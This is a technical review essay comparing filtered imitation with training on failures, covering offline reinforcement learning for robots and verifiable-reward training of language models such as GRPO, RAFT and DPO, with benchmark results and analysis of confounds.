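Kumar and colleagues count sparse rewards among the conditions that favor offline reinforcement learning, but several tests contradict this. *Decision Transformer* reports tests that gave each episode's total reward only at the end. On the hopping robot with medium-expert recordings, this change lowered CQL's score from 111 to 9. Top-fraction cloning, which needs only the total reward, scored 102.6.

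In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison across nine walking datasets. Cloning the top tenth averaged 78.2, CQL 40.8 and plain cloning 38.7. They also used Robomimic recordings from partly trained agents, in which about one episode in six succeeded. Cloning only the successes lifted a cube in 94 percent of trials and moved a can in 84 percent, compared with 60 percent and zero for CQL.

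The difference from Kumar and colleagues' results may come from what the delayed reward measures. In their tasks, the arm gets a reward of 1 when it holds the object, which is visible in its current situation. When a tester moves a whole episode's reward to the last step, that reward depends on how well the robot walked hundreds of steps earlier, which its final posture doesn't show. A Q-value based on the current situation can't predict such a reward well. This doesn't explain CQL's zero on the can task, where the reward is for success. Another offline method does much better on the same recordings, as described below, so the problem there seems specific to CQL.

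*Decision Transformer* reports results on a task in which the learner must pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in a third. All the recordings are random walks, and about 3 percent of them succeed. With 1,000 walks, cloning only the successful ones, about 30 in all, gave a policy that succeeded in 70 percent of trials. With 10,000 walks, the success rate rose to 95 percent. CQL succeeded in 13 percent of trials with either number.

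The Decision Transformer normally learns from failed episodes as well as good ones, but Omori and colleagues also trained it on the good ones alone. Its average score on the walking robots fell from 75.4 to 72.9, while its success rate on the arm tasks rose from 86 to 91 percent. The failed episodes therefore neither helped nor hurt much.

### Human demonstrations

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained the same learning methods on recordings made by machines and by people. On the machine recordings, BCQ, an offline method that restricts itself to actions like those in the data, beat plain cloning. BCQ lifted the cube in 91 percent of trials and moved the can in 75 percent, compared with 65 percent for cloning on both tasks. Cloning did better on the human recordings. With 200 demonstrations by one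 skilled operator, it put a square nut on a rod in 79 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for BCQ and 5 percent for CQL.

They also built a dataset that seemed ideal for learning from contrasts, with one human success and one human failure for every starting position of the can. Cloning all of it, failures included, succeeded 64 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for BCQ and 6 percent for CQL. So having matched failures in the data doesn't guarantee that a learner can use them.

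One likely reason is that people remember what they just tried and follow plans, whereas a basic Q-value method assumes that only the current situation matters. Giving the clone a memory of recent observations raised its success on a two-armed task from 17 to 71 percent, a bigger change than most of the differences between training methods. But offline reinforcement learning doesn't always do worse than cloning on human data. Kumar and colleagues' robot-hand recordings also came from people, and tuned CQL roughly matched cloning there.

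### The cost of tuning

A weak implementation of either method can determine which one scores higher in these comparisons. In *Implicit Behavioral Cloning*, Florence, Lynch and colleagues (2021) reran D4RL's human tasks with their own version of cloning. On the pen task, their ordinary clone scored 2,141 without using any reward, while earlier work reported 1,122 for cloning and 1,214 for CQL. On the hammer and door tasks, however, CQL's published scores were still well above those of their clone.

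The paper's main method, implicit cloning, scored 2,586 on the pen task. It trains a network to score the demonstrated action higher than generated counter-examples. This is still imitation rather than learning from failures, because nobody has tried the counter-examples or judged them bad. Training uses them to estimate the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. Sampling only from the better half of the demonstrations improved implicit cloning on five of the seven tasks where its score could change, and helped ordinary cloning less.

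Kumar and colleagues answer that offline reinforcement learning needs tuning too. On their 11 sets of expert recordings from mazes, robot arms and robot hands, untuned CQL beat cloning on one, tied on one and lost on nine. After tuning, it won on eight and lost on two, though some of the wins were within the margin of error. The tuning used no new trials. If the Q-values kept falling during training, they treated this as overfitting and added *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of the network. If the values settled, they added a different regularizer to use more of the network's capacity. For cloning, they ran the policies and reported the best version, which gave cloning an advantage.

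On a physical robot, every trial takes time and may break something. Kumar and colleagues and *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* both cite a study by Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, which found that cloning is the better choice when a developer can run only a few trials to pick a policy. Top-fraction cloning needs no trials to choose a fraction when episodes simply succeed or fail, since there is no fraction to choose. Omori and colleagues kept a fixed 10 percent for all nine walking datasets.

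### Robots that learn from their own attempts

In newer studies, the robot collects more data after each round of training, so the filtering is repeated. In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) started with policies that completed six simulated tasks 30 to 65 percent of the time. In each of 10 to 20 rounds, the policy made 200 attempts and they retrained it on everything collected so far. Cloning all attempts worked worst. Cloning only the successes helped at first, but the gains soon stopped. A method with a Q-function achieved significantly better results, and its lead grew with larger batches of data.

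That method never lowers the probability of a failed action. The policy imitates all the attempts, good and bad, and proposes several actions at each step. The Q-function then picks the one with the highest estimate. It learns from the failures which proposals to reject. When Dong and colleagues instead used the Q-function to weight the training examples, a softer filter, the policy improved on none of the six tasks. The winning method also uses more computation per move, and they didn't report filtered cloning with the same selection step. Part of its lead may therefore come from choosing among proposals rather than from better training.

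They repeated the test on a real robot arm that had to hang a roll of tape on a hook, with 5 demonstrations and three rounds of 30 attempts. The Q-function method improved the success rate by 30 percent, while filtered cloning didn't improve it. They suggest that the starting policy already captured the demonstrations fully, so training on its own successes added nothing new.

The company Physical Intelligence has tried a related idea on a much larger *vision-language-action model*, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$, first train a value function to predict how many steps remain until success. If an action improves on that prediction by more than a threshold, they label it "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the actions, with the label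 as part of its input, and at test time it gets the positive label. The policy they aim for is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid \text{positive},s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ describes the collected data. At $\beta=1$, their default, this is just the distribution of the positive actions. A perfect clone of those actions alone would be the same policy, so any benefit from the negative ones must come through better generalization. A larger $\beta$ makes real use of the contrast. If an action makes up 40 percent of all the data and 60 percent of the positive data, and there is one alternative, the policy takes it 60 percent of the time at $\beta=1$ and 77 percent at $\beta=2$.

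The robots made espresso, assembled boxes and folded laundry. Adding data from their own attempts and from human corrections more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour on espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. In a separate test, the starting policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing the wrong way. After two rounds of 600 attempts without human corrections, it succeeded 97 percent of the time.

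These gains were measured by comparing the model before and after more training, so they don't show what the negative labels contributed. A more direct comparison used the same T-shirt and shorts data for three methods. Advantage-weighted regression, which Amin and colleagues describe as in effect a kind of filtered imitation, succeeded fairly often but worked much more slowly. PPO, a policy-gradient method that does give bad actions negative weights, also fell far short, and was stable only when each update was very small. But advantage-weighted regression started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so its different starting point may partly explain its results. Amin and colleagues didn't test a plain success filter.

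*Verify, Act, Distill* (2026) tests filtering more directly. It trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, on the model's own episodes in a set of long simulated tasks. The model succeeded 70.6 percent of the time after training on only the successful episodes and 64.4 percent after training on all of them. Imitating failures hurt performance here, but the test doesn't show whether the failures could have helped if used in another way.

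*VLAW* (2026) suggests one such role. Its baseline, filtered cloning on a real robot, improved over two rounds. The full method adds a *world model*, a network that predicts the robot's camera images after each action. The method starts from real scenes, including ones where the robot failed, simulates many continuations in the world model, and keeps those that a reward model scores as successful. Adding these simulated successes to the training data gave substantially larger gains. The model still trains only on successes, so the extra improvement came from good examples that the robot's own attempts lacked.

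Researchers disagree on how else to use failures. *Failing Forward* (2026) observes that trainers of these models usually discard failures. It instead adds recordings of how to correct a failure, which the policy can imitate. *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization* (2026) gives failed movements a reward of −1, which reverses their gradient. *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) argues against training the policy directly on failures, because a collision shows what to avoid but not what to do. It uses collisions only to lower the value estimates of dangerous situations.

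### From robots to text

Most of the methods that beat filtered imitation on these benchmarks do so with a learned value function. Failures help them mainly by showing which moves don't lead to the goal. GRPO with an answer check has no value function and penalizes a wrong answer as a whole. The robot results are therefore better evidence for judging individual steps than for making whole failed answers less likely. Text also lacks the recurring situations that help a robot's value function.

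Filtering did well in the tests with delayed rewards, which are closer to math problems with checkable answers. In the key-and-door task, it raised the success rate from 3 percent to 95 percent when there were enough attempts to filter. A language model can produce thousands of attempts far more easily than a robot can. But the key-and-door task is the same every time, so one successful attempt shows how to succeed in the next, whereas a correct answer to one math problem may be little help with another.

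The early plateau in Dong and colleagues' study is more of a concern for language models, since it appeared with fresh attempts and a simple success filter. But their policies were small and began with 5 to 100 demonstrations, so they may have run out of new behavior sooner than a large pretrained model would. A language model's successes could be varied enough for filtering to keep improving the model for longer, and experiments with checkable answers can test this.

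## Language-model experiments where answers can be checked

On math and programming problems, researchers can use the same verifier to judge answers for both filtered imitation and contrastive training, so neither method gets more accurate labels. The results still range from a near tie to an advantage of more than ten percentage points for contrastive training, which also uses the failures. In most of these experiments, the methods also differ in some other way, such as how often the trainer draws new samples.

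### Bad steps in right answers and good steps in wrong ones

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write and solve new math problems modeled on the standard collections GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on these solutions, sampled 100 new solutions per problem from the trained models, and kept up to four different correct ones for another round of training. Imitating these selected solutions worked as well as doubling the number of problems.

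The model also learned more easily from its own solutions. Even with only one solution per problem, training on them beat training on the stronger models' solutions by more than one point. Setlur and colleagues found that the base model already gave a higher probability to solutions like its own, and they think this reduces memorization.

When Setlur and colleagues increased the number of self-written solutions from 10,000 to 50,000 for the same problems, accuracy leveled off, and on GSM8K it fell. They attribute this to the verifier, which checks only the final answer. In one of their examples, a girl has half the price of a $100 wallet, her relatives give her $45, and the question is how much more she needs. The model's solution doubles 100 to 200 for no reason, then halves 100 to get 50 and reaches the right answer, 5. Because the answer is correct, the whole solution is kept, and training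 on it makes the pointless doubling more likely too. To test this explanation, Setlur and colleagues deliberately inserted bad steps into correct solutions. A model trained on those solutions did worse than the model that had generated them.

Ordinary DPO on pairs of whole solutions, one correct and one incorrect, did not improve on SFT, even with more problems. It treats every step of a solution alike, whether good or bad.

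DPO worked much better when Setlur and colleagues first located the step at which each wrong solution became hopeless. Their measure of a step is the chance that the model can still recover after it:

$$Q_i=\Pr(\text{at least one of five new endings after step } i \text{ is right})$$

The procedure for each problem is:

1. Sample eight wrong solutions and split them into steps.
2. After each step, have the model write new endings, check their final answers, and estimate $Q_i$.
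3. Find the first step at which $Q_i$ reaches its lowest value.
4. Make a preference pair, with a correct solution as the chosen output and the wrong solution, cut off right after that step, as the rejected one.

If the estimates for a six-step solution are 1, 1, 0.8, 0, 0 and 0, the fatal step is the fourth. Allowing five endings helps separate fatal steps from recoverable ones. A step after which 30 percent of endings succeed has a $Q_i$ of 0.83, while one after which 2 percent succeed has a $Q_i$ of about 0.10. The loss excludes the text after the fatal step. The rejected output still includes the steps before it, although the theorem behind the method assumes that both outputs share those steps and differ only in the next one.

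DPO on these pairs matched the effect of eight times as many problems, though the gain in accuracy is smaller than that sounds. In the curves Setlur and colleagues fitted, the error rate falls in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of problems. An eightfold increase therefore removes about 27 percent of the errors on GSM8K and 10 percent on MATH, compared with 10 and 3 percent for a doubling.

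The method also used more information than the filter, because the verifier had checked many new endings for each wrong solution. A trainer could use the same kind of check to remove correct solutions with bad steps, and that would still be imitation. The comparison therefore shows the combined benefit of learning from wrong solutions and assigning credit to each step. Ordinary DPO failed, which suggests that the step-by-step credit was essential.

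Labels on whole answers are an even rougher guide when a model reasons at length. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 19,000 wrong answers by DeepSeek's R1, and another on 19,000 right answers to the same questions. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in two years of the AIME competition, with Qwen's own instruction-tuned model for comparison.

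| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's instruction-tuned version | 10.0 | 13.3 |
| Trained on wrong answers | 41.7 | 34.0 |
| Trained on right answers | 52.8 | 39.4 |

The wrong answers gave about three quarters of the improvement that the right ones did. R1 reasons far better than the model that copied it, and even its wrong answers contain useful habits such as checking a result or trying another approach. In an example Yang and colleagues analyze, a model adds up the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. It miscalculates 105 + 196 as 299 and so gets a total of 2,093. It then adds the numbers one by one, gets the correct total of 2,107, but goes back to 2,093. A filter would discard the correct check along with the error, and GRPO would make both less likely.

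A model would not necessarily improve by copying its own wrong answers, since they contain no better reasoning than it already has. But reducing the penalty on their correct steps may help. Yang and colleagues had a language model and a step-scoring reward model judge the steps in a 14-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. The two judges agreed that steps containing about 22 percent of the tokens were correct. Halving the penalty on those tokens raised the average score on four benchmarks slightly, from 67.4 to 68.5, but required two judges in addition to the verifier.

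### Correct answers sampled throughout training

When the trainer keeps drawing new answers from the current model, filtered imitation can come very close to GRPO. Xiong and colleagues compared the two on about 860,000 math problems, with four sampled answers per problem. For filtered imitation, they used a version of RAFT that trains only on answers the verifier marks correct, and RAFT++, which adds two features of GRPO: it corrects for the difference between the current model and the slightly older one that generated the batch, and it clips large changes.

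With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score on three math benchmarks rose from 23.6 to 52.3 with RAFT, 56.1 with RAFT++ and 56.3 with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model, it rose from 13.1 to 25.9, 27.6 and 28.4 with the same three methods, respectively. Two other methods that use failures did worse than RAFT++ on the Qwen model. PPO scored 52.5, and DPO with new pairs in every round scored 48.8.

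Unlike RAFT++, GRPO learns from failures and gives more weight to right answers on hard problems. Together, these two differences added only 0.2 points on Qwen and 0.8 on LLaMA.

RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed down after about 100 rounds and GRPO overtook it. By then RAFT++ had lost much of its *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible outputs. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on successes alone leaves too little variety for finding new solutions, and that failures help to preserve it. Loosening the clipping limit on increases in probability also helped RAFT++ keep more of its entropy, without any training on failures, and improved its results late in training.

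They also asked why GRPO does better than plain REINFORCE, which scores right answers 1 and wrong ones −1. When all four answers to a problem are wrong, REINFORCE lowers the probability of all four, while GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Removing such problems from REINFORCE helped most in their tests on LLaMA. Removing problems with four right answers did little, and so did dividing by the standard deviation of the scores. They therefore attribute most of GRPO's gain to dropping problems with no right answer.

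One of their results doesn't fit this explanation. Another variant of REINFORCE subtracted the group's average reward, which also gives every all-wrong group a weight of zero, but it earned no more reward than plain REINFORCE. The way the update treats mixed groups must therefore matter too. The explanation also can't account for any advantage of GRPO over RAFT, since RAFT also skips all-wrong groups, which contain no correct answers to copy.

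### A hundred problems and one draw of samples

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) tested filtered imitation under much less favorable conditions, with at most 100 training problems and samples drawn only once. Chaudhry asked whether GRPO outperforms filtered imitation because of which problems it learns from, since GRPO ignores problems where every answer gets the same score. If so, giving filtered imitation the same problems should remove most of the gap.

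The problems came from a program that writes counting puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver takes the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the even ones, keeps those divisible by 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each square, and finds the median, using the lower of the two middle values. The answer is 652. Every answer is a single whole number, so the check is exact. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, using LoRA, a technique that adjusts a small set of added weights.

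The base model first tried each puzzle eight times. A puzzle counted as easy if at least six attempts succeeded, medium if two to five did, and hard otherwise. There were three training sets:

- *Easy* had 100 easy puzzles.
- *Mixed* had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard puzzles.
- *Curated* had the 73 mixed puzzles on which the base model got between one and seven attempts right.

For filtered imitation, Chaudhry drew 192 answers per puzzle from the base model and trained on the correct ones. GRPO drew eight answers for each of eight puzzles at each of 300 steps, always from the current model. Both methods drew 19,200 answers on each of the easy and mixed sets. On the curated set, filtered imitation drew 14,016 and GRPO drew 19,200.

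Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and criterion for success before training. A difference counted if it was more than twice the spread between training runs and had the same sign on a separate set of longer puzzles. Chaudhry tried 27 settings for filtered imitation, nine per training set, to avoid comparing GRPO with a badly tuned baseline. For GRPO, Chaudhry used a single published recipe.

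The table shows averages over three training runs, tested on 300 new puzzles. Accuracy is measured on one answer per puzzle, built by choosing the most probable token at each step. Sampled accuracy is the average over eight random answers per puzzle. Pass@64 uses the first 100 test puzzles. The last row shows a single run that used the mixed set and rewarded any clearly stated final answer, right or wrong.

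| Training | Accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 67.3 | 42.5 | 98.0 |
| Filtered imitation, easy | 65.9 | 53.5 | 94.0 |
| Filtered imitation, mixed | 69.6 | 54.4 | 96.3 |
| Filtered imitation, curated | 66.9 | 51.2 | 95.3 |
| Three rounds of filtered imitation, curated | 70.1 | 58.5 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, easy | 74.3 | 70.1 | 95.7 |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8 | 77.1 | 96.3 |
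| GRPO, curated | 77.8 | 76.3 | 96.7 |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 63.7 | 60.3 | 94.0 |

On the curated puzzles, GRPO led by 10.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from 6.7 to 15.1. This was the registered comparison, and it met the criterion. Chaudhry added the comparisons on the other two sets after seeing the test results. GRPO led there by 8.4 and 9.2 points with equal numbers of samples, so its extra samples on the curated set are unlikely to explain its lead.

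Chaudhry had registered a prediction that training on the curated puzzles would close most of the gap, but filtered imitation scored 2.7 points lower when trained on them than when trained on the mixed set. Selecting the problems that GRPO learns from wasn't enough to reproduce GRPO's effect.

Filtered imitation barely improved the base model's accuracy. It raised sampled accuracy by 9 to 12 points, but the format reward alone raised it by 18, so filtered imitation may have taught the model little more than to finish its answers properly. Learning to finish answers properly can't explain GRPO's gain in accuracy, since the format reward lowered accuracy.

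Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from hard puzzles. The base model solved 29 percent of the hard test puzzles, models trained with one round of filtered imitation solved between 23 and 30 percent, and the model trained with GRPO on the mixed set solved 58 percent. The filtered data for the mixed set included at least one correct answer to 95 of the 100 puzzles, but only 595 of its 7,961 correct answers were for hard puzzles, which made up a third of the set. GRPO samples the same number of answers for each puzzle it draws and gives rare successes extra weight. Chaudhry notes that limiting the number of correct answers per puzzle might have narrowed the gap, but didn't test this.

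Fresh samples may account for some of the difference. Three rounds of filtered imitation, each sampling from the latest model, recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. But rerunning the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points, and the three rounds also involved more training. The other 7.7 points could come from GRPO's use of failures, its weighting of rare successes, its higher learning rate, its extra samples, or its sampling from a new model 300 times instead of three.

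The pass@64 scores show that GRPO didn't expand the set of puzzles the model could solve. The base model solved 98 percent at least once in 64 attempts, and no trained model exceeded that. GRPO made the model much more reliable on puzzles it could already solve occasionally. Filtered imitation does this too when it has unlimited samples and fits them exactly.

These results cover one artificial task, one base model and three runs per condition. GRPO's models wrote longer answers and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. On the main test, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points if all of filtered imitation's cut-off answers were counted as right. On the longer puzzles, GRPO's models hit the limit 20 to 55 percent of the time, and Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those results. The gap was small on GSM8K, which neither method trained on. Filtered imitation scored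 91 to 92 percent, GRPO scored about 93, and the format reward alone also gave 93.

Yang and colleagues also compared the methods on a single draw of samples with a very different model, one that had already learned to reason at length from R1's answers. They sampled 32 answers from it for each of 2,069 questions. Training on the correct answers lowered its average score on four benchmarks from 66.1 to 64.6. DPO on the same samples gave 65.8, and three policy-gradient methods that use incorrect answers gave between 66.6 and 67.4.

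The drop came entirely from AIME 2024, where filtered imitation lowered the score from 70.6 to 62.9. It slightly improved the model on the other three benchmarks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had already been trained on R1's better answers to many of the same questions, and that copying its own poorer answers made it forget them. But filtered imitation ran with three times the maximum learning rate and an eighth of the batch size of the other methods, and without the penalties that several of them use to keep the model close to its starting point. These settings may have changed the model much more, which would be harmful whether or not the other methods learned from failures.

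### Removing failures and fresh samples separately

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, removed failures and fresh samples from training separately, with models of three sizes. Each model reads two to five candidate programs, reasons about them without running them, and picks the only one that is fully correct. Such a model can later serve as a verifier where running code takes a lot of resources.

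Test runs showed which choice was right, so the researchers could train with an exact reward. GRPO trained on both correct and incorrect responses, sampled anew after every update. RAFT also sampled anew after every update but trained only on the correct responses. DPO used both correct and incorrect responses from a fixed set, and SFT used only the correct responses from that set. All the methods took the same number of training steps. The table shows how often the trained models picked the right program, averaged over four test sets. Random guessing would score 32.1 percent.

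| Model size (parameters) | SFT (neither) | DPO (failures only) | RAFT (fresh samples only) | GRPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 18.7 | 21.1 | 32.3 | 44.4 |
| 7 billion | 39.9 | 55.9 | 52.7 | 65.1 |
| 14 billion | 58.6 | 73.9 | 67.2 | 80.5 |

Removing failures from GRPO lowered scores by 12 to 13 points at every model size. Removing fresh samples lowered them by 23 points for the smallest model, 9 for the middle one and under 7 for the largest. For the two larger models, a fixed set of good and bad responses therefore worked better than fresh samples of only good ones. At 14 billion parameters, DPO also cost about a fifth as much per training step as GRPO, including the cost of creating its data.

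The gap between RAFT and GRPO is constant across model sizes, but its causes may differ. Only 73 percent of the smallest RAFT model's responses ended in a readable verdict, compared with 99 percent for GRPO, and unreadable responses counted as wrong. Among readable responses, RAFT was right about 44 percent of the time and GRPO about 45. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a model may fail to finish more often on harder questions. Still, much of what the small GRPO model learned from failures was probably to finish its answers. GRPO gave unreadable responses a penalty of −1, whereas RAFT discarded them.

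For the largest model, the result depends heavily on how RAFT chooses among correct responses. When Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained on all of them, the model scored 51.2 percent. When they kept at most five per question, it scored 67.2 percent, the figure in the table. Without a limit, easy questions dominate the training data. The 16-point gain from the limit is larger than the remaining gap between RAFT and GRPO. GRPO automatically gives easy questions less weight, so part of that remaining gap may also come from the balance between easy and hard questions.

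This task also makes failures unusually informative. If there are two programs and the model wrongly picks the first, the second must be right. With five programs, a failure rules out one of five answers, whereas a wrong answer to a math problem rules out only one number among a great many. This may be one reason failures helped much more here than in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, although the models and training settings also differed.

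Training on failures helped more on some test sets than on others. One set contained incorrect programs that passed at least 70 percent of their tests, which made them hard to tell from the correct one. On that set, the largest models scored 65.2 percent with RAFT, 66.8 with GRPO and 67.6 with DPO. The incorrect programs used in training had all failed at least half of their tests, and apparently failures on those easier comparisons taught the models little about subtle bugs.

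The results also depend on what the verifier has to do. Venkatkrishna and colleagues had each model compare every pair of programs, then ranked the programs by how many comparisons they won. They scored the ranking with a correlation that is 100 for a perfect order and 0 for an uninformative one. On this scale, GRPO's lead over RAFT grew from 7.2 points for the smallest model to 10.8 for the largest. The researchers trained each model only once because they lacked the computing power to do more, so differences of a point or two between methods may not be reliable.

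### Which comparisons isolate the failures

The table lists the main differences, apart from the use of failures, between each form of filtered imitation and the method it was compared with.

| Comparison | Advantage of using failures | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| RAFT++ and GRPO, Xiong and colleagues | 0.2 and 0.8 points | Weight of right answers |
| RAFT and GRPO, Venkatkrishna and colleagues | 12 to 13 points | Weight and number of right answers, learning rate, penalties for bad format and for drifting |
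| SFT and DPO, Venkatkrishna and colleagues | 2 to 16 points | Form of the loss |
| Three-round filtered imitation and GRPO, Chaudhry | 7.7 points | Freshness and number of samples, weight of right answers, learning rate |
| One-round filtered imitation and GRPO, Chaudhry | 8 to 11 points | Freshness of samples, weight of right answers |
| Filtered imitation and methods with failures, Yang and colleagues | 1 to 3 points | Learning rate, batch size, form of the loss |
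| Filtered imitation and step-level DPO, Setlur and colleagues | Eightfold instead of twofold data | Credit for steps, extra checks, form of the loss |

Only the RAFT++ comparison comes close to isolating the effect of training on failures, and it showed almost no difference in final accuracy. Venkatkrishna and colleagues also compared two methods with fresh samples, but their other changes could explain part of the gap. A cleaner test would be to run GRPO with every negative advantage set to zero, which would still be imitation but would keep the fresh samples and the extra weight for rare successes.

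The amount of data helps explain why filtered imitation did so much better for Xiong and colleagues than for Chaudhry. Xiong and colleagues had 860,000 problems, enough to show the model new ones in most rounds. Chaudhry's model trained four times on about 80 correct answers per mixed puzzle, so it saw answers to the same puzzle about 320 times on average. Such repetition can teach a model particular solutions without improving it on new problems. GRPO returned to each mixed puzzle about 24 times, generated eight new answers each time, and skipped the puzzle whenever all eight were right.

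The difficulty of the training problems matters for a similar reason. If a model already solves most of them, a filter that keeps every correct answer mostly trains it on what it can already do. If it almost never solves them, neither method gives it much to learn from. The gap between the methods should be largest on problems that the model solves occasionally, and Chaudhry's results on hard puzzles fit this. But giving those problems more weight doesn't require training on failures. Limiting the number of correct answers kept per question improved Venkatkrishna and colleagues' largest model by 16 points.

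Model size could explain some of the disagreement, but only Venkatkrishna and colleagues varied it systematically. They found that larger models depended less on fresh samples, but removing failures reduced performance by about the same amount at every size. This doesn't support the idea that a strong enough model no longer needs to learn from failures, at least for models that judge programs.

Which method looks better can also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Chaudhry's GRPO models were far ahead of filtered imitation on a single attempt but about equal to it with 64 attempts. In other experiments, training on failures mattered more when the model got several attempts. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training on failures alone gave the best average pass@16 of the reinforcement learning methods it compared, although it was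 weaker on a benchmark where the verifier flagged few of the wrong answers.

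## How lowering the probability of failures changes a model

Training on failures alone can improve a model only if the probability taken from wrong answers goes mostly to right ones. A failed answer contains no information about where that probability should go. Where it does go depends on how the model turns its internal scores into probabilities and on which other answers were already likely.

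### What one update does

At each position in a text, the model computes a score $z_v$, called a *logit*, for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

For a sampled token $y$, this gives $\log\pi_y=z_y-\log\sum_u e^{z_u}$. The derivative with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_y}{\partial z_v}=\begin{cases}1-\pi_y & \text{if } v=y\\ -\pi_v & \text{if } v\ne y\end{cases}$$

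A step of size $\eta$ that raises the probability of the sampled token $y$ adds $\eta(1-\pi_y)$ to its logit and subtracts $\eta\pi_v$ from the logit of every other token $v$. A step that lowers the probability of $y$ reverses these signs, so the logit of every other token rises by $\eta\pi_v$, with the largest increases going to the most likely alternatives.

Suppose four tokens could come next. A and D lead to wrong answers, and B and C lead to right ones. The table shows the effect of one step of size 1 applied directly to the logits. Real steps are much smaller and change parameters that also affect the model's predictions on many other texts.

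| Token | Before | After lowering A | After raising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| B (right) | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| C (right) | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| D (wrong) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Lowering the probability of A, a wrong token, changes the four logits by −0.40, +0.25, +0.10 and +0.05. The logits of both right tokens, B and C, go up, but so does that of the other wrong token. Raising the probability of B increases accuracy more, but it makes C less likely even though C is also right.

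Lowering a token's probability has a quite different effect when the model would hardly ever have written that token. Suppose a fixed dataset marks a token as wrong that has a probability of only 0.001, and the two alternatives have probabilities of 0.70 and 0.299. One step of size 1 moves the alternatives to about 0.78 and 0.22. The rejected token loses less than 0.001, so nearly all of the likelier alternative's gain comes from the other alternative. After five such steps, the likelier alternative is at about 0.99. This improves the model if that alternative was right, but makes it much worse if the other one was.

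Fresh samples would rarely contain such a token, but a fixed dataset can include it in every pass.

### Training on successes alone and on failures alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) separated the two halves of reinforcement learning by training one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on its right answers and another only on its wrong ones. Other copies were trained with PPO and GRPO, which used both. All of them trained on 7,500 problems from MATH, with eight newly sampled answers per problem in each batch. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved in one attempt and in 256. AMC23 and AIME are sets of competition problems.

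| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC23, 1 | AMC23, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |

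Training on failures alone raised pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did, even though it never directly raised the probability of a right answer. Training on successes alone also raised pass@1, but on MATH the resulting model fell behind the base model once each had four attempts. Its loss of almost six points on MATH is firmer evidence than the differences on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts, which amount to between one and three of only 30 problems.

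Entropy showed the same pattern. It stayed close to the base model's when training used only failures, fell quickly when it used only successes, and fell more gradually with PPO and GRPO. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) also reports that GRPO reduced the diversity of a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers on all six benchmarks, by each of three measures. Including failures in the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its diversity.

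With unlimited fresh samples, raising the probability of every right answer has the same average effect as lowering the probability of every wrong one, because raising the probability of all of a model's own samples equally would not change the model on average. In the example with four tokens, either kind of training would change the logits of A, B, C and D by about −0.21, +0.16, +0.07 and −0.02 on average. The difference in their results must therefore come from departures from these conditions, such as small samples and several training steps on one batch.

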